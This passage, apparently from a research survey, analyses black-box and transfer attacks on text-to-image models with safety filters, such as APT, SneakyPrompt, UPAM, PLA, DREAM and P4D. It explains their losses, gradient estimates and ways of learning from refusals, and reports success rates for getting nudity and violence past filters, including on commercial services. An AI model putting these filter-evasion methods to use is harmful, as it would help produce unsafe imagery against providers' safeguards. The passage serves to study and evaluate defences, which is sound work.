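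A score based only on the pictures could favour gibberish, so the full loss also includes a penalty for unnatural text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell_{\text{align}} + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{per}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{per}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\phi\big(s_t \mid [x, S_{t-1}]\big)$$

A frozen copy of Llama gives $p_\phi$, the probability of each suffix token $s_t$ given the text before it. Suppose one suffix has a similarity score of 0.50 and a penalty $\ell_{\text{per}}$ of 6, and another has 0.55 and 12. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the losses are −0.44 and −0.43, so the program picks the first suffix, which is more natural, even though its picture looks slightly less like a church. The program also lowers the probability of tokens close in meaning to the listed words, and checks for listed words assembled from several tokens.

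The program then fine-tunes Llama on the best suffixes to make it more likely to write similar ones. APT computes gradients only in this step, and only for Llama, the model that writes the prompts. AdvPrompter trains its suffix writer the same way.

After training, Llama writes a suffix for a new prompt without searching. In Liu and colleagues' timings for nudity, APT took 13.5 hours to train and 41 seconds to test, whereas testing took 33 hours for UnlearnDiffAtk and 76.5 hours for P4D. If those times cover all 200 test prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk took about ten minutes per prompt. APT's search was only slightly faster, at about eight minutes for each of its 100 training prompts, but it saves time because the training carries over to new prompts.

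### APT's results under a word filter

Liu and colleagues tested four safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD; SLD-MAX; Receler, which adds small trained modules to the noise predictor; and AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder to resist adversarial prompts. For each model, they chose I2P prompts that had produced nothing unsafe on it, used 100 for training and tested on others. They counted any prompt containing a listed word as a failure. They used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect violence.

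| Test | Prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 200 | 2.00% | 18.50% | 41.50% | 61.50% |
| Nudity, SLD-MAX | 200 | 2.50% | 52.00% | 62.50% | 70.50% |
| Nudity, Receler | 200 | 1.00% | 16.50% | 41.50% | 36.50% |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn | 200 | 0.50% | 3.00% | 9.50% | 30.50% |
| Violence, ESD | 84 | 1.19% | 52.38% | 67.86% | 73.81% |
| Violence, SLD-MAX | 242 | 1.65% | 28.51% | 30.99% | 20.66% |
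| Violence, Receler | 116 | 0.86% | 37.07% | 67.24% | 43.97% |
| Violence, AdvUnlearn | 97 | 0% | 35.05% | 60.82% | 65.98% |

P4D did better than APT in three of the eight tests (both tests on Receler and the violence test on SLD-MAX), although the paper says that APT achieves the highest rates by a significant margin. UnlearnDiffAtk also beat APT in the SLD-MAX violence test. In each of the other two violence tests, APT led P4D by five prompts. APT's clearest wins were for nudity on ESD and AdvUnlearn. They are impressive because APT has access only to the target's pictures, while P4D computes gradients through the target.

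Both the conference paper and the longer online version give the success criterion as the judge flagging none of a prompt's three pictures as unsafe, which is almost certainly a slip that reverses the intended meaning. The test prompts had all produced nothing unsafe to begin with, so a suffix with no effect would score close to 100% under that rule, but suffixes from an untrained Llama scored between 5% and 17% in the nudity tests. Liu and colleagues also say they follow P4D's procedure, in which one unsafe picture out of three is enough.

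### A phrase written by hand

APT doesn't attach its suffix directly to the test prompt. It first adds a short fixed phrase, written by the researchers, that introduces a person into the scene. Liu and colleagues tested the phrase and the trained model separately, which makes it possible to see what each contributes:

| Nudity tests | ESD | SLD-MAX | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, no phrase | 13.5% | 17% | 15.5% | 5% |
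| APT without the phrase | 17% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 2% |
| Phrase alone | 32% | 6.5% | 30.5% | 19.5% |
| Phrase and untrained Llama | 25% | 39% | 26% | 8.5% |
| Full APT | 61.5% | 70.5% | 36.5% | 30.5% |

Without the phrase, APT hardly improves on an untrained Llama. Liu and colleagues explain that a language model's output depends on the text it continues, so the phrase steers it towards the right subject. With the phrase, training makes a large difference on ESD and SLD-MAX. On Receler most of the successes come from the phrase, which succeeds on 61 of the 200 prompts by itself, compared with 73 for the full method. The gap is also small in the violence tests on SLD-MAX and Receler, where APT beats the phrase alone by six and five prompts respectively.

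The most surprising result is for AdvUnlearn, where the phrase alone succeeded about twice as often as P4D, which had full access to the model. AdvUnlearn's training against adversarial prompts evidently did not protect it from a few plain words.

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk look for tokens that bring back content the original prompt tended to produce before the safeguard was in place. APT's phrase instead adds a new subject to the scene. Its successes show that the safeguard doesn't cover some ordinary-looking requests, but they don't show that the original request can get past it.

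### Word filters and readability

The word filter in these tests used the same list that APT had learned to avoid, as in MMA-Diffusion's main test. But the filter accounts for little of APT's lead over the white-box methods, because in the nudity tests it blocked an average of only 2.75% of UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts and 10.88% of P4D's, compared with 1.5% of APT's. Only Ring-A-Bell lost most of its prompts to the filter, with 96.63% blocked.

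Without the word penalties, APT learns to use the forbidden words. In the nudity test on ESD, the filter then blocked 87% of its prompts, and its success rate fell from 61.5% to 9.5%. But about 73% of the prompts that got past the filter worked, compared with 63% for the full method. Avoiding the words seems to weaken the prompts somewhat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

Removing either part of the picture score also lowered the success rate, to 38.5% without the reference pictures and to 30.5% without the comparison with the word list.

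APT's prompts had a mean perplexity of 167 when measured with another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 2,776 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 4,599 for P4D and 11,646 for Ring-A-Bell. They are readable mainly because a language model writes them. APT's perplexity penalty contributes little, since removing it raised the mean only to 198.

The means also exaggerate how easily a filter could catch the older methods. UnlearnDiffAtk's perplexity scores have a standard deviation of about 11,700, more than four times their mean, so a few extreme prompts probably account for much of the average. One example, a long user-written prompt with five tokens added in front, scores only 55. The users' original prompts in the same figure score from 22 to 215, so a filter strict enough to stop that example would also reject some of them. The researchers measured perplexity but used only the word filter in their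 success tests, so it is unknown how many prompts a perplexity filter would stop.

A trained suffix writer is also specific to one kind of content. On SLD-MAX, Liu and colleagues trained new suffix writers for illegal activity, self-harm and shocking pictures, which succeeded on 25%, 25% and 38% of the 100 prompts in each category. The one trained for nudity succeeded on only 12%, 8% and 31% of the same prompts. P4D, which starts from scratch on every prompt, succeeded on 25%, 22% and 33%.

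### Learning from refusals

An earlier method used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for them. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, start with a description that a filter blocks and replace the offending words with strings assembled from CLIP's vocabulary. A small network, the policy, assigns a probability to each choice. The program sends the new prompt to the service and computes a reward:

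$$r = \begin{cases} \cos(\text{picture},\ \text{original description}) & \text{if the service returns a picture} \\ -\,q/(10\,Q) & \text{if the service blocks the request} \end{cases}$$

CLIP computes the similarity, $q$ is the number of the current attempt, and $Q$ is the maximum number of attempts, 60 by default. A refusal on attempt 30 gives a reward of −0.05. The search ends when a picture's similarity exceeds 0.26. The policy's loss is $-r \ln \mathbb{P}$, where $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability the policy assigned to its choices. Minimising this loss makes rewarded choices more likely and penalised ones less likely. The gradient goes through the policy network, so the search doesn't need access to the service's internals.

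To demonstrate this harmlessly, the researchers gave DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, an added filter that blocked cats and dogs. Prompts with nonsense strings in place of the animals' names still produced pictures of them. The cat and dog examples printed in the paper took one or two attempts each, while some for sexual or violent content took up to 39. SneakyPrompt's main result was that it also obtained unsafe pictures from DALL·E 2 with the service's own filter on, even though nobody outside OpenAI knew how that filter worked.

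Yang, Hui and colleagues define the bypass rate as successful prompts divided by total queries, so it isn't comparable with rates that divide by the number of prompts. They also distinguish one-time use of a prompt from reuse, because a prompt that worked once may fail when the generator starts from different noise.

### Estimating a gradient from pairs of trials

SneakyPrompt has to search again for every description. UPAM and PLA instead train a language model to rewrite descriptions, as APT does, but they use the target's pictures to estimate a gradient. The program shifts the rewriting model's weights $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $\Delta$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses:

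$$g(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon\Delta) - L(\theta - \epsilon\Delta)}{2\epsilon}\,\Delta$$

For the earlier two-dimensional loss, $L(x, y) = (x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$, the true gradient at $(0, 0)$ is $(-2, -2)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$, the two losses are 1.62 and 2.42, and the estimate is $(-4, -4)$. With $\Delta = (1, -1)$, both losses are 2.02, and the estimate is $(0, 0)$. Both estimates are wrong, but their average equals the true gradient. Averaging more estimates reduces the noise but requires generating more pictures. The noise also increases with the number of weights.

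Safeguards can also leave the search without a direction. If the service refuses both requests, the two losses are equal and the estimated gradient is zero.

Peng, Ke and Liu (2024), in *UPAM*, deal with this by learning from the refusals themselves. They add a small set of adjustable weights, an adapter, to a frozen LLaMA model, and try ten random changes to it at a fixed distance from the current setting. In the form given in Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, the program averages the directions that brought back a picture:

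$$g(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(\psi + r z_n)\, z_n$$

Here $\psi$ denotes the adapter's weights, $z_n$ is a random direction of length 1, $r$ is the distance, and $\Phi$ is 1 if a picture comes back and 0 if not. Suppose the program tries four directions in two dimensions and only $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ succeed. The step then points along $(0.4, 0.2)$. If every trial fails, the program searches further away.

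Once the generator reliably returns pictures, the program moves the weights partway back towards refusal, since prompts that pass very easily tend to give harmless pictures. It then uses paired trials to make the pictures resemble the target, leaving out any part of the step that would bring back refusals.

Most of UPAM's tests used harmless subjects. Peng and colleagues declared ten kinds of object forbidden, including kites, pizzas and teddy bears, and guarded three generators with a word list and an image checker. The generators were openly released substitutes for DALL·E, DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen, not the live services. An attack succeeded if a retrieval model given the returned picture ranked the right caption first among 100. UPAM succeeded in 36% to 40% of cases, while the best earlier method in the 2024 comparison succeeded in 8% to 9%.

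Much of that success comes from getting past the safeguards. On the DALL·E substitute, removing the stage that learns from refusals cut the success rate from 38.37% to 0.22%, while removing the stage that improves the pictures cut it only to 23.25%.

The 2025 version adds SneakyPrompt to the comparison. SneakyPrompt succeeded in 12% to 15% of cases on the same objects and used 344 to 453 queries per prompt, whereas UPAM needed about 170 during training and one at test time. A variant of UPAM trained first on other open generators needed only ten training queries and succeeded in 20% to 25% of cases.

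The gap between UPAM and SneakyPrompt is hard to judge. Any search that took more than ten minutes counted as a failure, and SneakyPrompt's searches on the DALL·E substitute averaged over nine minutes. In a separate test on that model, where both methods searched for a prompt for each of 200 explicit descriptions, SneakyPrompt succeeded on about 48% and UPAM on 68%. SneakyPrompt succeeded on only 9% in the main test on explicit content, although it searches prompt by prompt in both tests. The results tables also list identical success rates, search time and perplexity for SneakyPrompt on two different generators and datasets, which is probably a copying error.

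*PLA*, by Lyu, Liu and colleagues, uses the same kind of paired estimate but handles refusals differently. When the new gradient is zero, the program reuses the previous one. If refusals leave it with no gradient at the start, it replaces the black pictures the service returns with random noise, which amounts to picking a random direction. The loss compares the returned picture with both the original description and a picture that an unguarded generator, usually Stable Diffusion 1.4, makes from that description.

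On 100 nudity prompts from I2P, the method succeeded with at least one of four pictures for about 91% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SLD, averaged over three automatic judges. MMA-Diffusion scored 73% to 78% and SneakyPrompt 20% to 41%. How the method handled refusals mattered a great deal. On SDXL, with Stable Diffusion's built-in checker as judge, the full method's success rate was 95.37%. It fell to 58.44% with the plain estimate and to 78.33% without the random restart.

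These rates are hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues chose prompts with a nudity rate above 50%, and their tables don't show results for these prompts without an attack. Hsu and colleagues, who chose prompts in a similar way, found that more than half produced nudity on Stable Diffusion before any attack. Lyu and colleagues also name the same three classifiers both as the checks a picture had to pass and as the test of whether it was unsafe. One classifier with the same settings can't both pass a picture and flag it, and the main text doesn't explain how the researchers combined the three.

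### Learning a distribution of prompts

A developer who wants to repair a safeguard needs many different failures, but a method rewarded only for success may keep producing variations on one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, train a language model to sample from the whole range of prompts that defeat a given system. They give each prompt $x$ an energy $E(x)$, which is low if its picture matches a description of the unwanted content, and define the ideal distribution as

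$$q^*(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low energy and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody has samples from $q^*$ to train on. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's distribution $p_\theta$ is from $q^*$, can be rewritten so that it needs only samples from the language model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(x) + \beta E(x)\big] + \log Z$$

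The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. Dividing the rest by $\beta$ gives a loss with two parts. The energy pushes the model towards prompts that work, and $\log p_\theta(x)$ penalises it for concentrating on a few of them.

Suppose there are only three prompts, with energies of 0, 0 and 1. A model that minimised energy alone could put all its probability on the first. With $\beta = 1$, the full loss is lowest when the probabilities are about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the model samples both low-energy prompts often and the third occasionally.

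The prompts were still too alike, so Li, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between the prompts' sentence embeddings. BLIP-2, a model that relates pictures to text, scores the pictures. The tester can look for another kind of failure by changing only the description.

DREAM assumes that the tester owns the system but still avoids computing gradients through it. An exact gradient requires storing intermediate results, which take about 2.3 GB of memory per denoising step for each picture, or over two terabytes for 30 steps and 32 pictures at once. A word filter also has no gradient to compute. DREAM therefore uses paired trials too. It starts with four estimates per update and halves the number every ten updates, on the reasoning that early updates choose the region to explore and need to be more reliable. It also adds part of the previous estimate to each new one to reduce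 noise.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared DREAM with ten earlier methods on five safeguarded models and four filters. They report that DREAM had higher success rates and that its prompts were about as varied as those in human-written collections. Fine-tuning a model on DREAM's prompts also helped it resist harmful prompts it had not seen.

### How closed the target really is

All these methods treat the target as a black box, but most use some outside knowledge of it. APT trains against the word list that the filter uses. SneakyPrompt needs a text encoder similar to the service's, and PLA needs an unguarded generator that can draw the forbidden picture. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* criticises black-box methods more broadly for often assuming knowledge of specific defences, which limits their use on commercial services.

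Newer methods still target closed models but write prompts differently. *GenBreak* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on known adversarial prompts, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. *JANUS* criticises such large trained generators as resource-intensive and instead learns a much smaller set of mixing weights. The method in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) needs no training, because its models take both the prompt and the resulting picture as input before the next attempt.

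Testing a system through its output images covers every step a user's request passes through, including any rewriting of the prompt. But a harmless image may mean that the generator has lost the concept or that the prompt was poor.

For example, when APT was run without its fixed phrase, AdvUnlearn's failure rate for nudity was 2%, which would make it seem almost secure. With the phrase, the rate was 30.5%.

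## Tests of transfer between models

APT needs the target's pictures, and P4D needs its weights. A tester who has neither, or who wants to send a hosted service as few requests as possible, can search for prompts on an open model and then try them on the service. This works only if the prompts transfer, and GCG's suffixes transferred better to some chatbots than to others. Several groups have measured transfer between image generators by taking prompts found on one model and running them on others.

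Only text can be moved freely between models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each token by 768 numbers and version 2.0 by 1,024, so an embedding optimised on one doesn't fit the other. Chin and colleagues designed P4D to map its embeddings to the nearest real tokens, partly so that its prompts would transfer.

### Between four safeguards

Chin and colleagues collected the nudity prompts that P4D-N had found on each of four safeguarded models and ran them on the other three and on plain Stable Diffusion. The paper reports percentages only, but they fit whole numbers of prompts, given here in brackets:

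| Tested on | Found on ESD (196) | Found on SLD-MAX (90) | Found on SLD-STRONG (57) | Found with a negative prompt (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 17.78% | 19.30% | 41.27% |
| SLD-MAX | 94.90% | 100% | 71.93% | 71.43% |
| SLD-STRONG | 96.94% | 83.33% | 100% | 71.43% |
| Negative prompt | 62.24% | 31.11% | 17.54% | 100% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 81.12% | 55.56% | 47.37% | 90.48% |

The 100% entries are true by definition, because each column contains only prompts that had already worked on that model. A rerun from different starting noise would score lower, especially on ESD and the negative-prompt model, where the prompts worked with fewer than eight of ten new seeds on average. On the two SLD models the averages were above nine.

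Prompts transfer from ESD to SLD-MAX far more often than the reverse. Of the 196 prompts found on ESD, 186 also worked on SLD-MAX, but only 16 of the 90 found on SLD-MAX worked on ESD. Chin and colleagues' search method probably explains much of this difference. For these tests they switched off SLD and the negative prompt during the search, so a prompt "found on SLD-MAX" was optimised on an unprotected model and kept if it also got past SLD-MAX. That search did not involve ESD's retrained weights, whereas prompts found on ESD had to work on those weights from the start.

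The choice of starting prompts also favours ESD's column. For each model, Chin and colleagues dropped the prompts on which its safeguard already failed, which left 361 for ESD but only 204 for SLD-MAX and 112 for SLD-STRONG. So at least 157 of ESD's 361 prompts already defeated SLD-MAX before any search, and at least 249 defeated SLD-STRONG. Transfer rates of 95% and 97% are less impressive when so many of the original prompts needed no attack, and the paper does not report how often those originals succeeded on the other models.

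In the bottom row of the table, ESD's prompts worked more often on SLD-MAX (94.90%) than on plain Stable Diffusion (81.12%). This is odd because SLD-MAX is plain Stable Diffusion with a correction that should reduce nudity. Chin and colleagues say the plain model was version 1.4. The row would make more sense if the plain model were version 2.0, which they used for the negative-prompt tests, but nothing in the paper confirms this.

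They also pooled the 405 distinct prompts found on the four models, and 151 of them (37.28%) worked on all four. At least 98 of the 151 must have been found on ESD, because only 53 of the prompts found on the other three models worked on ESD at all. At least half of ESD's prompts therefore worked on all four models, compared with at most about a quarter of the rest.

P4D-K, which inserts tokens into the original prompt, gave a similar matrix. The prompts it found for ESD worked on SLD-MAX 91.06% of the time and on the negative-prompt model 55.31% of the time. The prompts it found for SLD-MAX worked on ESD 32.56% of the time, which is higher than P4D-N's rate but still low.

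### APT and the retrained text encoder

Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with APT's nudity prompts. Their four models include AdvUnlearn, the only one in either matrix whose safeguard changes the text encoder. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages:

| Tested on | From ESD (123) | From SLD-MAX (141) | From Receler (73) | From AdvUnlearn (61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
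| ESD | 123 (100%) | 62 (43.97%) | 33 (45.21%) | 39 (63.93%) |
| SLD-MAX | 73 (59.35%) | 141 (100%) | 53 (72.60%) | 47 (77.05%) |
| Receler | 51 (41.46%) | 56 (39.72%) | 73 (100%) | 43 (70.49%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 12 (9.76%) | 16 (11.35%) | 8 (10.96%) | 61 (100%) |

The printed table is labeled "P4D-N" in its corner, as is the one in the conference version, but the text attributes the prompts to APT. The text is right. APT succeeded on 123, 141, 73 and 61 of the 200 test prompts for the four models, and every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of the matching total. P4D succeeded on only 19 of AdvUnlearn's test prompts, and no whole number out of 19 gives the table's 63.93%. The label is probably left over from P4D's own transfer table.

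Prompts found by attacking AdvUnlearn worked well on the other models, but few prompts found by attacking the other models worked on AdvUnlearn. Perhaps AdvUnlearn is simply harder to attack. If each prompt had a fixed strength and worked on every model whose threshold it exceeded, prompts that worked on the hardest model would work on all the others, and only the strongest prompts found on the other models would work on the hardest one.

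APT's success rates allow a rough check of whether prompts transfer poorly to AdvUnlearn simply because it is harder to attack. APT succeeded on 61.5% of ESD's test prompts and 30.5% of AdvUnlearn's, so if difficulty were the only factor, about half of the ESD prompts should have worked on AdvUnlearn, but only 9.76% did. For the Receler prompts, the same calculation predicts 84%, and the result was 10.96%. The predictions are crude because each model had its own test prompts, but the gaps are so large that difficulty alone probably doesn't explain them. To work on AdvUnlearn, APT's prompts evidently have to be fitted to that model in particular.

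Differences in the text encoder may explain why prompts transfer better to some models than to others. ESD, SLD-MAX and Receler all keep Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, so a prompt has the same embeddings in all three. AdvUnlearn's retrained encoder gives the noise predictor different embeddings for the same words. This explanation is inferred from four models, and Liu and colleagues don't test it. Farashah and colleagues' results with TEA support it, since retraining the encoder made three published sets of prompts almost useless on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

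Transfer doesn't require a shared encoder, though, because prompts found by attacking AdvUnlearn worked on the other three models 64% to 77% of the time. This may be because APT writes readable English. AdvUnlearn's encoder must still represent ordinary words well enough for the model to draw ordinary pictures, so a prompt that works through its plain meaning should still work with a different encoder, while one that relies on a peculiarity of the original CLIP encoder probably won't.

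The 64% to 77% figures also have no baseline. AdvUnlearn's test prompts were ones it had handled safely, but the other models may have failed on some of them before APT added anything. Some of the apparent transfer may be due to the researchers' handwritten phrase, which had succeeded by itself on nearly a third of the test prompts for ESD and Receler.

### Shared encoder or shared training

Models in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 family share an encoder, and their noise predictors started from the same weights, trained on the same pictures. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the predictors' common origin to explain transfer. It argues that erasure changes the link between text and picture but leaves the visual content in the model, so an input that produces that content in one erased model may also produce it in another.

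One transfer attack uses the original Stable Diffusion as a surrogate, repeatedly erasing a concept and searching for an embedding that brings it back. The resulting embedding should work on erased models that weren't used in the search, but a user of a hosted service can't type an embedding. This limit matters because typed prompts found on other models seldom work on AdvUnlearn, even though it changes only the text encoder and leaves everything the noise predictor learned intact. Shared visual content may therefore be necessary for transfer, but it isn't enough to make typed prompts transfer.

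Separating the two explanations requires models that share an encoder but not their training, or the reverse. A transfer test of UnlearnDiffAtk comes close. Its developers optimised nudity prompts on ESD, built on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ran them on three versions of plain Stable Diffusion and on the same versions edited with Forget-Me-Not:

| Tested on | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.07% | 90.27% |
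| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.94% | 42.48% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 46.02% | 54.87% |
| Forget-Me-Not on 1.4 | 83.80% | 81.69% |
| Forget-Me-Not on 2.0 | 40.84% | 39.44% |
| Forget-Me-Not on 2.1 | 47.18% | 49.30% |

These percentages have different denominators from those in the two matrices. The figures for the plain models seem to be out of 113, the number of prompts that ESD had handled without an attack, and those for Forget-Me-Not out of the full set of 142. Both totals appear to include prompts for which the search had failed on ESD, whereas the matrices include only those for which it had succeeded.

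Moving from version 1.4 to 2.0 roughly halved the success rate. The UnlearnDiffAtk paper attributes this to version 2.0's training data, which had been strictly filtered to remove nudity. But version 2.0 also has a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, so this comparison can't separate the two causes. Version 2.1 uses the same encoder as 2.0 but was trained with a looser filter, and UnlearnDiffAtk's successes rose from 48 to 62 of the 113 prompts. The training therefore made a difference even when the encoder stayed the same.

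That difference may have little to do with transfer. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt and adds tokens to it, and the plain models have no safeguard, so the result depends heavily on how readily each version produces nudity from the original prompt alone. Running the original prompts on all three versions would have shown how much the added tokens contributed, but the transfer table doesn't include those results.

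*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested transfer with harmless subjects. It searched for suffixes that make a generator draw something other than what the prompt describes, such as a sleeping lion instead of a roaring one. The original words don't help produce the target picture, because they ask for a different one. Suffixes made for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1-base worked on that model but not on the other, and neither set worked on OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

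Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the "large" size of CLIP, while version 2.1 uses the "huge" size of OpenCLIP, whose text encoder has more layers and produces wider embeddings. The paper wrongly assumes that the two text encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters, and concludes from this that training data probably plays the main role in the failure. But the comparison changes the encoder's size, its training data and the noise predictor all at once, so any of them could have caused the failure.

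P4D's matrix includes the same kind of transfer, with a very different result. Its negative-prompt model runs on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has the OpenCLIP encoder, while ESD runs on 1.4. Prompts found for ESD still worked on the negative-prompt model 62.24% of the time. Transfer can therefore occur between separately trained models with different encoders, even for 16-token prompts that P4D-N built from scratch.

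The difference most likely comes from the task. P4D can use any words that help produce nudity, including ordinary words related to it, and many of those words will also work with another encoder. A suffix that has to override the subject named in the prompt may depend more on how a particular encoder combines tokens. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits AdvUnlearn's results, in which readable prompts transferred well to models with a different encoder.

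It would also mean that nudity is an unusually favourable case. Many different descriptions can produce it, and almost any nude picture counts as a success. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* reports that searches for typed prompts have difficulty restoring narrow concepts, such as the face of one celebrity. Both matrices cover only nudity, so they can't show whether prompts for a particular face, or for an erased object such as a French horn, would transfer as well.

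*Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) has a design better suited to testing how much transfer depends on a shared text encoder. It takes triggers found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tries them on two generators with the same CLIP encoder but different structures and weights, and on a third that encodes prompts with the language model BERT. The paper illustrates the comparison with example pictures. These can show that transfer is possible, but measuring the encoder's contribution would require success rates on all three models and results for the same prompts without triggers.

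### From open models to commercial services

By early 2024, Chin and colleagues had tried P4D's prompts on generators outside their original four. They used only the P4D-K nudity prompts that had already worked on all four safeguarded models. The reported rates fit a set of 114 prompts:

| Generator | Success rate | Prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 56.14% | 64 |
| Midjourney | 30.70% | 35 |
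| DALL·E 3 | 8.77% | 10 |

These rates are for the best prompts available. P4D-K had found 384 successful prompts, so the 35 that worked on Midjourney are about 9% of the total, and the 10 that worked on DALL·E 3 are under 3%. Some of the prompts left out might also have worked, so the rates for the whole collection could be higher. Selecting prompts this way still makes sense for a tester, because trying them on several open models first requires no queries to the service and leaves fewer prompts to send.

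SDXL's weights are public, although the paper groups it with the closed models. It belongs to the Stable Diffusion family and uses version 1.4's CLIP encoder alongside a second, larger one, so a fairly high rate isn't surprising. Chin and colleagues consider the Midjourney result more important because Midjourney is outside that family, and they take it as evidence that P4D's prompts work across different architectures. But Midjourney hasn't published its architecture, so nobody outside the company can tell which parts it shares with the open models. The prompts may also have worked on Midjourney because of their ordinary words, since P4D-K keeps the original prompt. Sending Midjourney the 114 original prompts without P4D's tokens would have tested this.

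DALL·E 3 refused some of the prompts, and most of the pictures it returned contained no nudity. The paper doesn't separate these outcomes, although they have different implications. A refusal shows that a filter flagged the request, while a harmless picture could mean that the generator can't draw the content, that it represents the tokens differently, or that the service rewrote the prompt before passing it to the generator.

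Liu and colleagues also trained APT on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model, and sent the resulting prompts to two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. They describe the transfer as strong, but their evidence is a few pictures, with no success rate or count of failed attempts. The pictures show that at least some prompts got through, but not how often the method worked. Liu and colleagues also don't compare these results with those from the handwritten phrase alone, which had accounted for much of the success on some open models.

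The transfer matrices between open models don't account for the filters on commercial services, where a prompt must pass a filter and then still produce the unwanted picture. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that filters and generators represent the same prompt differently, so a filter can classify a prompt as harmless while the generator still follows its original meaning. A search on an open model with no prompt filter gives the tester no information about whether a prompt will pass one.

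*GenBreak*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, tries to deal with both steps. It criticises earlier methods for failing to balance harmfulness with avoiding detection, since some produce very harmful pictures from prompts that filters easily catch. The researchers train a language model against open generators, where they can run as many trials as they need, to write prompts that are hard to detect but still produce harmful pictures. They then test 100 of the finished prompts on commercial services.

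*GenBreak* tests transfer more fairly than P4D in one respect, because it tries each prompt only once on each of three services. Its success rates therefore don't benefit from repeated attempts, unlike the 83.33% reported for Midjourney in the *MMA-Diffusion* tests, which allowed ten prompts per description. But automatic judges decide which pictures count as unsafe, and changing the judge was enough to reduce the share of prompts counted as successful against ESD from most to almost none. Success rates on services are therefore much easier to interpret when people have checked the pictures.

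## Human-checked audits and tests of public services

An automatic judge can mistakenly flag a harmless picture or miss an unsafe one. Researchers measure the first kind of mistake with precision, the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe, and the second with recall, the share of unsafe pictures that the judge flags.

Suppose people look through 1,000 pictures and find 100 unsafe ones. A judge flags 60 of those, along with 90 of the 900 harmless pictures. Its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%, and its precision is 60 out of 150, or 40%. It reports a success rate of 15% when the true rate is 10%. In general,

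$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A judge with equal precision and recall therefore gets the rate right, even if it is wrong about many individual pictures.

The same judge does far worse on a well-defended service. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures are unsafe, it flags 6 of them and, at the same false-alarm rate, 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its precision falls to about 6%, and it reports a success rate of 10.5% when the true rate is 1%. Generating several pictures per prompt adds to the error. If false alarms are independent, this judge would count 27% of prompts with three harmless pictures as successes.

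A search makes the judge's false alarms even more of a problem, because it is rewarded for any picture the judge flags. If the judge reliably flags some kind of harmless picture as unsafe, the search will learn to produce more pictures of that kind.

### Comparing the judges with people

Kharlapenko and colleagues work at White Circle, a company that sells AI security. In September 2026, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, measured how often the field's usual judges agree with people. They labelled about 1,300 pictures from several services as harmless or weak, borderline, or explicit, and counted only the explicit ones as unsafe. These are the results for nudity, with precision first and recall second:

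| Service | Explicit pictures | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 (28%) | 67% / 8% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 70% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 (16%) | 60% / 12% | 19% / 88% | 51% / 73% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 (33%) | 71% / 24% | 33% / 95% | 68% / 71% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 (25%) | 17% / 5% | 29% / 95% | 56% / 91% |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 (53%) | 88% / 55% | 70% / 83% | 87% / 76% |

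NudeNet's recall was between 5% and 24% on pictures from Google's two Nano Banana models and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2. These percentages imply that it found only 13 of the 122 explicit pictures. The services return only pictures that pass their own checks, so they have probably removed the obvious cases before NudeNet is applied.

InternVL2, a general vision-language model, has the opposite problem of flagging too many safe pictures. Its precision on the same four services was between 19% and 35%, only slightly better than the 16% to 33% it would have scored by flagging every picture. On GPT-Image-2, it must have flagged about 60 of the 64 pictures.

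NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, where nudity was common. That fits Chin and colleagues' manual check, which found few false alarms among P4D's pictures on ESD. So the audit doesn't show that NudeNet-based results on open models are inflated. With the precision and recall found on Leonardo.ai, the rate measured with NudeNet would be about five eighths of the true rate.

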